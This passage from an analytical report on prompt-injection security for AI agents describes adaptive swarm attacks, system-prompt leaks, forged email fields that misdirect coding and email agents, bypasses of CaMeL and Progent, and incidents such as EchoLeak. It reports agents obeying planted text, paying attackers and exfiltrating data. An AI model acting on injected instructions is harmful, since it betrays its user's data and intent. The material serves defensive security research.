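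The nine configurations included one with no defence, six single defences and two combinations. All the single defences except one eventually gave up most or all of the secrets:

| Defence | Round of the near-complete leak |
|---|---|
| Filtering of the attacker's messages | 39 |
| Written rules against revealing secrets | 49 |
| Delimiters around the user's text | 84 |
| A written order of priority for instructions | 247 |
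| Rules both before and after the user's text | 277 |
| Filtering of the chatbot's responses | None in 500 rounds |

The successful filter was ordinary code that blocked any response containing text from the chatbot's instructions. Nothing leaked in three runs of 5,000 attacks each. Like the advocates of action policies, Deep and colleagues conclude that software outside the model has to enforce security.

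The principle is sound, but the test was almost bound to give this result. Deep and colleagues counted leaks by searching the responses for the secrets and for passages from the instructions, which is nearly the same comparison that the filter makes. If the chatbot had spelled out a secret letter by letter or encoded it, the filter would have let it through and the scoring would not have counted it. The researchers acknowledge that both the filter and the scoring can miss such leaks. Most of the team work for Swept AI, a company that sells this kind of testing.

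The task was also unusually easy to define because the filter had the exact text of everything it was protecting. An email agent's owner can't list every sentence in the inbox that would be harmful to disclose, and some attacks, such as an instruction to delete a calendar entry, disclose nothing for the filter to catch. The filter is worth using for passwords and access codes, though keeping them from the model is safer still.

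The test provides better evidence about how long testers need to persist. The defence that repeated its rules before and after the user's text had leaked only a fragment after 25 rounds, but nearly everything by round 277. In each of the five failures, a sudden large leak followed a long period with little or no leakage, so a short test would have missed it.

### Attacks by teams of agents

By the autumn of 2026, the newest models largely resisted the attacks that people had written for Gray Swan's competition. Recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude followed them less than 1% of the time. But in November, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) concluded in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that developers had not solved prompt injection.

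The researchers built 100 scenarios in which an agent uses one set of tools for a user's request but also has access to unrelated tools. In one, the user wants to book a tutoring session, and the attacker wants the agent to record a particular blood pressure and heart rate in a health tracker. The attacker controls text in the last tool result the agent receives. An attack succeeds only if the agent's next step is to call the tool the attacker chose with almost exactly the values the attacker wanted.

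Most earlier tests gave the attacker a harmful goal. A model may refuse to steal a password because it recognises theft, even if it would obey a stranger's instruction to do something innocent. Tests with harmless goals show whether the model can ignore instructions that did not come from its user. Actions that are harmless on their own can also cause harm together. For example, listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are each routine, but together they amount to a ransomware attack.

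The attacker was a swarm of 16 agents in eight teams of two. Each team started with a different strategy, taken from a collection the researchers had built by attacking an older Gemini model. Each agent could test up to 20 versions of its text, which gave the swarm up to 320 queries per scenario. After each test, the agent received a score that rewarded partial success, such as calling the right tool with the wrong values. The agents posted notes for one another and could look up the best attempts so far.

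The table gives the share of scenarios in which each model resisted every attempt by the strongest swarm, which ran on Gemini 4 Argon, Google's most capable model at the time:

| Model under attack | Resisted 150 queries | Resisted all 320 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
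| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

The last three are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They are capable, but the swarm broke 99 of the 100 scenarios against each.

Argon did far better, which shows that developers can make real progress. Yet the swarm had broken 13 scenarios against it after 150 queries and 34 after 320. If the chance of success per query had stayed the same, the total would have been about 26. The difference is small enough to be luck, but nothing indicates that the swarm's success rate was falling.

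Resistance also depended heavily on which model was attacking. When the swarm ran on one of the three Flash models, Argon resisted 150 queries in every scenario. A developer who tested only with those attackers might have reported a perfect score. Kurakin and colleagues found that Argon, as an attacker, returned to promising approaches sooner than weaker attackers did. It was also better at disguising the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's task, a method that had worked in the 2025 study.

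Two further experiments suggest that attackers could do better than the main results show. In the main test, the researchers kept the collection of strategies fixed. When they started with an empty collection and let an Argon swarm add each success to it, the share of scenarios in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 queries fell from 34% to 5%. They did not report this experiment with Argon as the defender. In the other experiment, a swarm running on Gemini 3.8 Flash could read Argon's private reasoning, and Argon's resistance fell from 100% to 92%.

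These figures are for models rather than the products people use. The researchers switched off the Gemini models' safety classifiers and the defences Google places around the models. A real attacker would also not get a score after each attempt unless they had set up a copy of the agent. A model that records a false heart rate might still refuse to send its user's passwords to a stranger.

Kurakin and colleagues also ran a smaller test with Google's external defences turned on, using 80 AgentDojo scenarios, most of which have openly malicious goals. The attacker ran on GLM-5.3 and had only 25 queries. The target was Gemini 3.6 Flash as Google sells it to businesses. The attack succeeded in 6 scenarios, and a publicly available attack succeeded in 2.

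The difference between 99 scenarios out of 100 and 6 out of 80 cannot all be attributed to the outside defences, because the attacker, the goals and the number of queries also changed. A comparison with the 2025 study is also rough, but more informative. In that study, the attacker eventually succeeded in every scenario against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, and half of the successful searches needed no more than 13 queries. An attacker with 25 queries now does much worse against a cheaper Google model with its defences on.

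### What repetition adds

Anthropic publishes attack success rates for different numbers of attempts, which show how much persistence helps an attacker. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, includes a test by Gray Swan. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100.

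If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 4.7%, this gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The published figures are lower, and much lower at 100 attempts.

The likely reason is that some scenarios are harder to break than others. Suppose that attacks have a 7.5% chance per attempt in 63% of scenarios and no chance at all in the rest. This simple model comes very close to the published results:

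| Attempts | Published | Same chance in every scenario | No chance in 37% of scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.1% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

Real scenarios surely don't divide neatly into two groups, and other mixtures would fit as well, but any variation in difficulty has the same effect. Attacks succeed early in the easy scenarios, and later attempts are spent on the hard ones. Calculations that apply a single average success rate to every attempt therefore exaggerate what an attacker gains by repeating similar attacks. The earlier example of 100 emails, each with a 1% chance of success, assumed a single rate.

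The levelling off should not reassure an owner much. Anthropic explains that Gray Swan drew the attacks from a fixed pool, chosen because they had worked on several models. An attacker who has used up the pool can write new attacks, which may succeed in scenarios where the old ones always failed.

Newer models have much lower rates. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results from July for a benchmark of indirect injections:

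| Model | Success within 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Not quoted | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Not quoted | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Not quoted | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Not quoted | 20.0% |

If every attempt had the same, independent chance of success, the attack success rate after 15 attempts would have been about 3% for Opus 5 and 7% for Opus 4.8, so repetition again helped the attacker less than this calculation predicts.

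These figures aren't directly comparable with those for Opus 4.5 because they come from a different benchmark. TechFeed reports that the new benchmark, with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, replaced the older one because Claude models had nearly perfect scores on it. Anthropic developed the new benchmark with Gray Swan and two government institutes. Like the older one, it uses a set of existing attacks, so it doesn't show how Opus 5 would do against a swarm that could revise its text 320 times.

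Anthropic's own adaptive tests show that a perfect score can quickly become outdated. Claude Opus 4.5 operated a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard while an attacking tool called Shade made up to 200 attempts to hijack it. With extended reasoning on, the model resisted every attack, and Anthropic said it would develop stronger ones. For the next version, Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports an attack success rate of 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200 in a similar setting. With safeguards on, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a coding environment, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts.

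It isn't clear whether Opus 4.6 was weaker at using a computer or faced a better attacker. The test may also have had only 14 scenarios, since the published rates after 200 attempts all match fractions of 14, such as 11/14 for 78.6%. If so, one more scenario in which an attack succeeded would raise the rate by about seven percentage points.

Limiting how many messages a stranger may send doesn't necessarily limit how many attacks they can try. An attacker can rent access to the same model, build a similar agent and search for a working text in private, so the victim sees only the finished attack. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated attacks that had succeeded against Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again on the same model. Such attacks would probably work less often on a real agent, because the attacker has to guess its instructions, tools and earlier conversation.

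### Attacks outside the laboratory

None of these tests measures how often attackers try prompt injection, or how often they succeed against agents in ordinary use. Kurakin and colleagues mention real cases in which academics hid text in their research papers asking language models to write favourable reviews. Products also have exploitable flaws, although finding a flaw does not show that anyone has used it to attack a customer. Deep and colleagues cite a flaw from March 2026 in Claude's extension for Chrome, which allowed a malicious web page to plant instructions and extract data as soon as someone visited it.

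Ordinary attackers may be much less persistent than a swarm of 16 agents, but they don't have to concentrate on one victim. Anthropic points out that a single malicious text on a public page could affect any agent that reads it. If 10,000 agents read the page and 0.2% obeyed, the attacker would control 20 of them. The true number would probably be either much higher or close to zero, because agents that use the same model tend to react to a text in the same way.

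A long record of failed attacks is encouraging but hard to interpret, because attackers don't choose their attempts at random and the next attacker may be more skilled than all the others. Willison (2026) discussed an AI assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempts. If those attempts had been a random sample of everything an attacker might try, the success rate would almost certainly be below 0.1%. Willison still advises against using an agent where an injection could cause irreversible damage.

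### Evidence that would settle the dispute

No test can show that a model will recognise every malicious instruction, because the next attacker may think of something new. But tests could settle whether attacks on a particular product are rare and expensive, as developers claim.

Such a test would use the product as customers receive it, with its filters on. The attackers would include both people and the strongest available models. They would have a full description of the defences and continue until they stopped making progress. The results would include the share of scenarios broken after each number of attempts, how much each successful attack cost, and how many ordinary tasks the agent completed with the same settings. Independent testers would need to repeat the test for each new model, since defences that stopped every attack last year may fail against newer attackers.

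Published results are still far from this. VentureBeat compared the security documents for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.x and Meta's Llama models, and found that only Anthropic showed how attack success rose with the number of attempts. Kurakin and colleagues have since done so for Gemini, but their main test left out the external defences, and a small test that included them stopped at 25 queries.

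Developers could also publish how many planted instructions their agents encounter in use, how many of those the agents obey, and how they found the ones that their filters missed. Counts of blocked attacks alone would not help, because they omit the attacks that filters fail to recognise.

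## What do rules outside the model miss, and what do they cost?

Supporters of action policies say that rules in ordinary code give guarantees that training and filters can't. Critics reply that the guarantees cover less than they seem to, that the rules make agents much less useful, and that few people have tried hard to break them. Narisetty and colleagues favour rules outside the model but share the last concern. Most published results come from static tests, which also made filters and trained models look secure until Nasr and colleagues attacked them.

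### False data without an instruction

When an email agent fetches a message, the tool returns a record with separate fields for the sender, the subject and the body. The mail service fills in the sender, but whoever wrote the message controls the body. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can exploit this mix of sources without planting any instruction. In agent data injection, the attacker disguises false data as data that the agent has reason to trust.

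Suppose the owner asks the agent to send a contract to the address in Alice's latest email. An attacker sends an email whose body imitates the end of one email and the start of another from Alice. Ordinary software has exact rules about where a field ends, so it treats all of this text as part of the body. A language model has no such rules, so it may read two emails and send the contract to the attacker's address.

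Separating instructions from data doesn't prevent this, because the agent hasn't confused the two. It follows its owner's instruction and uses the email as data, but misidentifies which data came from Alice. Training the model to ignore planted commands doesn't help, and neither does filtering them out, because there is no planted command. A second model that checks whether the action fits the request will probably approve it, since the owner did ask the agent to send the contract.

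The same weakness affected three real products, the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. They treated a stranger's comment on a software project as advice from the project's maintainer and ran the command it recommended. All three prompt the user for approval before running a command, but Claude Code's prompt described this one as the maintainer's suggestion, so even a careful user would have been misled.

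Choi and colleagues added 108 data injections to AgentDojo and tested an agent running GPT-5.2 with various defences. The benchmark's original instruction injections succeeded in only 0.0% to 0.7% of test cases, and in 0.2% when the agent had no added defence. Data injections succeeded in 22.2% to 50.0% of cases under every defence except CaMeL's strict mode, which stopped them all. The table shows what some of the defences cost in usefulness:

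| Defence | Data injections that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL, strict mode | 0% | 36.5% |

Prompt Guard, the filter with the 50.0% rate, detected none of the 108 data injections. A model that compared the agent's actions with the owner's request did only slightly better than Prompt Guard, with a rate of 45.4%.

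With random field names, the software adds an unpredictable suffix to "sender" and the other labels. A forged record will lack this suffix. The defense worked when the agent looked up a particular field. It failed when the agent processed a whole list, for example by adding up all the transactions in an account, because the agent included the forged entry.

Software usually prevents forged fields by altering or removing the punctuation that marks a field's end. This is harder with language models because they also accept poor imitations of that punctuation. In tests on GPT-5.2, forged records with the wrong punctuation succeeded 35.8% to 43.3% of the time. In separate tests on six models with the same kind of data, removing every character that might serve as a marker cut the forgeries' success rate to 3% or less. But the models then answered only 68% to 72% of ordinary questions correctly,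 down from 81% to 85%, because web addresses and file names also contain those characters.

With two separate models but no policies, CaMeL let through 25.0% of the data injections because the quarantined model extracted false values. Adding policies in the normal mode reduced this only to 23.1%, or two fewer successful attacks out of 108. The reduction was small because of a programming error. When the quarantined model extracted a value, the software lost the label marking it as untrusted, so later checks accepted it. The 23.1% is therefore weak evidence about CaMeL's design, but it shows that a small coding mistake can remove most of a guarantee's effect.

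Strict mode also labels the result of a step as untrusted if the agent's program took that step only because of something in an untrusted email. This stopped every attack, but the agent completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as it did without a defence. The attacks were also fixed in advance, so Progent might do worse than 22.2% against an attacker who studied its rules.

### Attackers who adapt

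The language model that writes and updates Progent's rules is an obvious target for an adaptive attacker. In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues reported an attack on it in which they left Progent free to widen its own permissions. Their planted text described the malicious action as a routine step that someone had already authorised, hoping to get the model to add it to the permitted actions.

Attacks succeeded in an average of 25.8% of test scenarios without Progent and 4.2% with it. Under the adaptive attack, the average with Progent was 2.6%. Progent's developers had found similar rates, about 0.5% to 4.2%, in their own adaptive tests with GPT-4o.

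The adaptive attack was probably weak, since it did worse than a standard one. The researchers suspect that its mild wording, meant for the rule-writing model, also made the agent less likely to obey it. They tried only one hand-made attack on one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which also wrote the rules. They used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo suites, and in one suite no attack worked even without a defence. The researchers work for a company that builds security tools of this kind, and nobody had peer-reviewed the results.

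Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *AutoDojo*. A language model revised each attack over six rounds, and the only feedback it received after each round was the number of times the attack had succeeded. The results cover AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel suites. Attack success is the share of test cases in which the revised attack achieved its goal.

| Model | Tasks completed without attack: no defence / Progent / CaMeL | Attack success: no defence / Progent / CaMeL |
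|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% / 63.2% / 26.3% | 52.4% / 7.7% / 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% / 73.7% / 52.6% | 8.7% / 1.5% / 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% / 57.9% / 28.1% | 34.7% / 3.6% / 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.5% / 78.9% / 38.6% | 16.5% / 4.6% / 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% / 63.2% / 40.4% | 1.8% / 0.5% / 0.5% |

Both designs held up much better than PIGuard, a filter that stopped every static attack on GPT-4o-mini but let through 28.0% of the revised ones. Designs that rely on a model's judgement while the agent works were more vulnerable to the revised attacks. DRIFT, for example, plans the permitted steps in advance and has a model judge any departure from the plan. Revising the attacks raised their success rate against DRIFT on GPT-4o-mini from 2.6% to 6.4%.

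Whether the protection is worth the drawbacks depends on the model. CaMeL made a large difference to GPT-4o-mini, which is easy to manipulate, but on Claude Haiku 4.5 it reduced attack success by about one percentage point and task completion by about 30. This comparison is biased against CaMeL because the attacker had only six rounds and didn't know which defence it faced. More persistent attackers have done far better against trained models, and protection against them is the main reason to accept the drawbacks of rules.

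### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

Many of these results come from tasks that suit fixed rules. According to *AgentDyn*, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. For example, an agent asked to pay a bill stored in a file can decide at the start to read the file and then send the money.

All 60 of *AgentDyn*'s own tasks require the agent to revise its plan as it works. They also contain useful instructions from outsiders, such as a shop's request to log in before paying, so an agent that ignores every instruction it finds will fail. The table gives results for two models. Attack success is the share of test cases in which a static attack achieved its goal.

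| Defence | GPT-4o, tasks completed without attack | GPT-4o, attack success | Gemini 2.5 Pro, tasks completed without attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% | 51.7% | 20.6% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% | 36.7% | 1.1% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% | 25.0% | 1.6% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL writes its whole program before it reads any outside data, so it couldn't adapt. Progent can change its rules, but the model that writes them made more mistakes when there were dozens of tools. Over a long task, these mistakes added up until Progent was blocking almost every tool the agent needed.

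CaMeL's score of zero probably exaggerates the problem. Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of their tests on these tasks because it needs extensive policies written for each suite. *AgentDyn* also told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, although CaMeL and Progent can use human approval to handle exceptions. The results show how badly such systems can perform without well-fitted policies and a person to consult. They are less informative about security, because the attacks were weak by the standards of the newest models.

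The loss of usefulness may be avoidable. ROPE, a newer design by several of the AutoDojo researchers, checks where the sensitive parts of a tool call, such as the recipient of a payment, came from. It blocks the call if they came from untrusted text rather than the user. On the *AgentDyn* tasks with GPT-4o-mini, an agent using ROPE completed 43.3% of tasks, compared with 46.7% without it. The success rate of revised attacks fell from 59.1% to 2.9%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, task completion fell from 36.7% to 25.0%. The researchers were also testing their own system.

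### Wrong labels and hidden signals

Rules about provenance depend on correct labels, and Narisetty and colleagues found no adequate explanation of how to assign them in any of the systems they surveyed. Most designs treat everything the user types as trusted, so if the user pastes in a paragraph from a malicious website, the attacker's text gets the same label as the user's request. The deployed form of FIDES also treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it, which is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults.

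Private information can also leak without the agent sending any of it. Suppose an agent's program downloads a public web page only if a private email mentions a job offer. Whoever runs the website can learn whether the email mentions an offer by seeing whether the program downloaded the page. This is a side channel, a way of learning about data from a system's behaviour.

One yes-or-no answer reveals little, but answers add up. A six-digit login code has a million possible values, and 20 answers can distinguish

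2²⁰ = 1,048,576

values, enough to identify the code. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two side channels in their own system. One used an indirect dependency like the one in the example, and the other used an error that the attacker could trigger. Strict mode tracks many such dependencies, which is partly why it blocks so much legitimate work.

### Harm within the rules

A policy can't block an attack that uses only actions the policy permits. In one of Ma and colleagues' tests, the user asked a banking agent to pay the December bill, to which the attacker had added a notice saying that the payment account had changed. The PIGuard filter let the bill through because nothing in it looked like an instruction, and the agent paid the attacker.

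A rule that lets the agent make payments would not have stopped this. Limiting payments to known accounts would have, but it would also block payment of a new supplier's first bill. Checking where the account number came from doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the genuine number would have come from the same file. The system has to refuse the payment or ask the owner, who may know no more about the new account than the agent does.

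An attacker can influence more of what an agent does when the user's request leaves more unspecified. With no defence, static attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 43.3% of cases when the user gave every detail, and in 87.5% when the user asked for something like completing a to-do list from a web page. AgentDojo has only four tasks of the second kind in the suites tested, so the exact figures are uncertain. Progent and DRIFT kept attack success low on these tasks for most models, partly because their rules often let the agent only read. Allowing only reading prevents the attack but can also prevent the agent from doing anything on the list.

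Other attacks need no forbidden action. Choi and colleagues got ChatGPT and Claude to name the wrong person when a user asked who had sent an email. Rules on sending messages or money don't apply to an answer, but the user may send money because of it. In the AutoDojo tests, all seven attacks that succeeded against CaMeL on GPT-5.4-mini were in the travel suite. One of the attacker's goals in that suite is a false hotel recommendation, which may explain why those attacks succeeded.

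Rules can also cover what an agent tells its user. For their AgentDojo tests, Choi and colleagues extended CaMeL's policies to detect untrusted data that could affect the agent's answers. But people mostly want an email agent to give them information from other people's emails, so a rule that keeps untrusted data out of its answers would leave it with little to report.

### Costs and adoption

In the CaMeL researchers' own tests with OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed under attack only modestly, from 84% to 77%. Narisetty and colleagues report that it also used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens, so a task that normally costs 10 cents would cost about 28 cents.

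Ma and colleagues found much larger losses in task completion, between 25 and 51 percentage points depending on the model. They used different models, left out the Workspace suite and measured task completion without an attack, so the results don't contradict each other. A more capable model might write better programs for CaMeL to run, but capability alone doesn't prevent the losses. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which completed the most tasks without a defence, also had the largest drop with CaMeL.

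Progent's loss in the same tests was smaller, between 4 and 11 points. The loss was larger on the small model that Narisetty and colleagues used, where the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%. Progent also made about 15 times as many calls to a language model for each task, because it wrote rules at the start and reviewed them after each tool call.

These figures don't include the work of writing policies. CaMeL's developers supplied policies for AgentDojo, but a company would have to write its own and revise them whenever it added a tool. Having a model write them saves this work but brings back the mistakes that Progent made on longer tasks.

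Few companies seem to have accepted these drawbacks. In a 2026 SC Media article, the security company Sophos reported that no mainstream agent software had adopted CaMeL or the dual-model design, naming Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot's agent and Gemini CLI. It also said that no version of CaMeL was ready for commercial use. Sophos sells security products and was recommending other measures. Its article was published before the autumn, so some companies may have adopted these designs since. Narisetty and colleagues mention a deployed form of FIDES but don't say who uses it.

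Simpler limits are more common. Most agent software includes some form of sandbox, according to Sophos, though users often have to switch it on.

Companies may also be waiting for clearer evidence of danger. Sophos describes the best-known attacks as research demonstrations and knows of no large-scale disaster at a company so far. It also cites a Google study of public web pages that found 32% more malicious injection attempts in February 2026 than in November 2025.

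### Testing the rules properly

Narisetty and colleagues propose a test in which the attacker knows the policy and tries to evade it. The attacker would search for effective wording, forge records of where data came from, try to persuade the owner to approve harmful actions, and look for side channels. The testers would record how often attacks succeed, how many tasks the agent still completes, how often it asks for approval, and how much extra computing it needs. The researchers' own experiment covered only a small part of this test.

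The other results suggest some additions. Some tasks should be open-ended, and people who haven't seen the attacks should write the policies. Some attacks should use only permitted actions, and a false answer should count as a success for the attacker. The testers should also run the same model without the rules, because some newer models already resist many attacks on their own.

If successful attacks remained rare and the agent still completed most of its open-ended tasks, supporters would have a strong case for using such rules in general-purpose agents. If attacks were rare only because the agent refused most of its work, the rules would suit mainly narrow, predictable jobs. The supporters' case would be weaker still if attackers often succeeded through actions the rules permit.

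## Do several layers fail independently?

Filters, trained models and action policies all miss some attacks. How much defence in depth helps depends on whether they miss the same ones.

### The arithmetic of shared failures

Suppose an email agent has three layers, each of which misses 10% of attacks. If the layers fail independently, knowing that one has missed an attack says nothing about the others. The share of attacks that gets past all three is

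0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now suppose that 5% of attacks defeat all three layers for the same reason, perhaps because they look like a genuine company policy. This is a common-cause failure. Each layer still misses 10% of attacks overall, so it must miss some share q of the remaining 95%:

0.05 + 0.95q = 0.10, which gives q ≈ 0.053

If the layers fail independently on those remaining attacks, the share that gets past all three is

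0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.050, or 5%

That is fifty times the first figure. Someone who tested each layer separately would measure 10% in both cases and couldn't tell them apart. Further layers with the same weakness hardly help:

| Layers | Attacks that get through, independent failures | Attacks that get through, 5% shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.26% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
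| 4 | 0.01% | 5.00% |

The figures in both columns are for a fixed mix of attacks, but attackers can change the mix. An attacker who discovers the shared weakness will send only attacks that exploit it, and nearly all of them will get through.

Even independent layers may give less protection than the table suggests. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of beating all three layers at once, an attacker needs about 1,000 attempts on average. But if the attacker can see which layer blocked an attempt, and can keep whatever worked against the others, beating each layer takes about ten attempts, and beating all three takes about 30.

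Adding layers also increases false alarms. Three filters that each block 1% of harmless emails together block almost 3% if their mistakes are independent.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers hoped that ordinary bugs would be similarly independent. In N-version programming, several people write separate programs from the same specification, and the machine runs them all and takes the majority answer. In 1986, Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently.

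Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of another program they had good reason to trust.

Six of the programs never failed, and the least reliable was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply only about 127 shared failures. The result was about 100 standard deviations from what independence predicts, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently.

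Their published counts also make it possible to calculate how often three programs chosen at random would fail together:

| Event on one input | If failures were independent | In the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| One given program fails | – | 1 in 1,400 |
| At least two of three fail | 1 in 920,000 | 1 in 27,000 |
| All three fail | 1 in 6.4 billion | 1 in 910,000 |

The last row is the closest to defence in depth, where an attack succeeds only if every layer misses it. Three programs together were far more reliable than one, but they all failed about 7,000 times as often as multiplying their individual failure rates would predict. These inputs were random, whereas an attacker would search for the one in 910,000 that defeats all three.

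About half of the faults affected more than one program, and the shared faults appeared in programs from both universities. For instance, to check whether three points lay on a straight line, several programmers tested for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are simply harder than others, so different people get them wrong. Similarly, a planted instruction that reads like an ordinary office note could be hard for several layers to detect.

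### What diversity still buys

The result annoyed supporters of the method, above all Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students. They argued that a stricter development process would have removed most of the faults. In a later UCLA study, 82 faults were removed before the programs were accepted, and only one pair of them was identical.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson argued that counting identical faults is the wrong measure. Many of the faults that made their programs fail together were in unrelated parts of the code and looked nothing alike, yet the same input triggered them. The UCLA researchers hadn't tested whether failures were independent. A NASA-led group did test this, using 20 programs written by a method close to UCLA's, and it also rejected independence. This is one side's account of a bitter dispute, but the NASA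 result is hard to dismiss, especially because one of the critics belonged to the NASA-led group.

Diversity did help in both experiments. Taking a majority vote of three programs lowered the average failure rate by a factor of roughly 17 in Knight and Leveson's data (from 0.0007 to 0.00004) and roughly 30 in NASA's (from 0.006 to 0.0002). Knight and Leveson objected to predicting the method's reliability by multiplying failure rates, but they never claimed that the method was useless. They also warned that their result came from one small problem and might not carry over to others.

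Some engineers used diversity more modestly. Swedish railways ran two separately written signalling programs, and if the two disagreed, the signals turned red. Nobody had to know which program was right, because stopping the trains was safe. Similarly, a drone can land when its sensors disagree, though this has the drawbacks described earlier, and an email agent can leave a message unsent.

Interest in N-version programming has revived because language models write programs cheaply. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people have begun generating many versions from one specification. If the same model writes every version, there is reason to expect them to share mistakes.

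### One object, two sensors

In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) deceived both a camera and a lidar with a single physical object. These sensors would seem to be a better combination than two similar programs, because the camera measures light and colour and the lidar measures distance. The researchers used software to adjust the shape of an everyday item, such as a traffic cone, until the recognition software for both sensors missed it. They changed the shape because it affects both the camera's image and the lidar's points, whereas colour affects mainly the camera.

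The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time in tests on recorded driving data, using fusion software from two openly available driving systems. A 3D-printed version of the object also worked when real sensors captured it. In a simulator, a car running one of the systems hit the object every time. The attackers knew the recognition software in detail, and nobody drove a full-sized car at the object, so we can infer little about how easily an outsider could do this on a road. The result does undermine the assumption that deceiving two kinds of sensor requires solving two unrelated problems. FusionRipper, the satellite-spoofing attack on Apollo, had already defeated fusion in a different way, by exploiting the software that combines the readings.

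Instruments that measure different things may also share a weakness in their electronics or power supply. Xiao and colleagues explain that most sensors contain similar amplifiers, converters and cables, and that researchers have interfered with all of these using electromagnetic signals. Three copies of one instrument are even more likely to share a weakness. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration affected all three parts of a triplicated system.

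### EchoLeak

In June 2025 the company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search its user's emails and documents. An attacker could steal private data by sending one email, and the user didn't have to click on anything. Several controls failed along the way:

1. A filter for planted instructions let the email through because its instructions seemed to be addressed to a person.
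2. When the user later asked a related question, Copilot retrieved the email together with private documents and followed the instructions.
3. Code that removed outside links from Copilot's answers missed a link in an unusual format.
4. The user's browser would load images only from approved sites, but one of those sites, a Microsoft service, could pass the request on to the attacker.

Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers.

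These controls shared no single fault. The researchers found a way past each one and combined the bypasses in one message, so the difficulty of the attack was closer to the sum of four searches than to their product. But all the controls depended on recognising an instruction, a link or a trustworthy address. None of them reduced Copilot's permissions, so it still had the lethal trifecta of access to private data, exposure to strangers' text and a way to send data out. Blocking all automatic image loading in answers would have closed this channel, however the attacker worded the email.

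### A security scanner as the way in

A new layer is also new software that needs access, which attackers can exploit. In March 2026, an attack on LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to language models, started this way through a security tool.

The incident reports establish fairly well how the compromise of Trivy led to the compromise of LiteLLM. Trivy, made by the security company Aqua, scans software for known vulnerabilities. According to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026), a criminal group called TeamPCP used an Aqua service account on 19 March to publish a poisoned version of Trivy. LiteLLM ran Trivy in the automated process that checked and released its code. According to the *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the main public repository for Python software, the poisoned scanner exposed a token, and the attackers then published versions of LiteLLM containing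 malware that stole passwords and keys. Those versions appeared on 24 March. LiteLLM's *Security townhall updates* (2026) also trace the attack to Trivy.

The two accounts differ on how long the malware was available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, while PyPI reports 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI runs the repository, so its figures are probably more reliable. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that in August an analyst linked an archive of data stolen in the attack to 2,488 corporate domains.

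TeamPCP had also attacked another company's security scanner. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* explains that such tools run where developers keep valuable credentials. A scanner doesn't need the token that publishes the product, so running it in a separate environment without that token would have kept its benefit and removed this risk.

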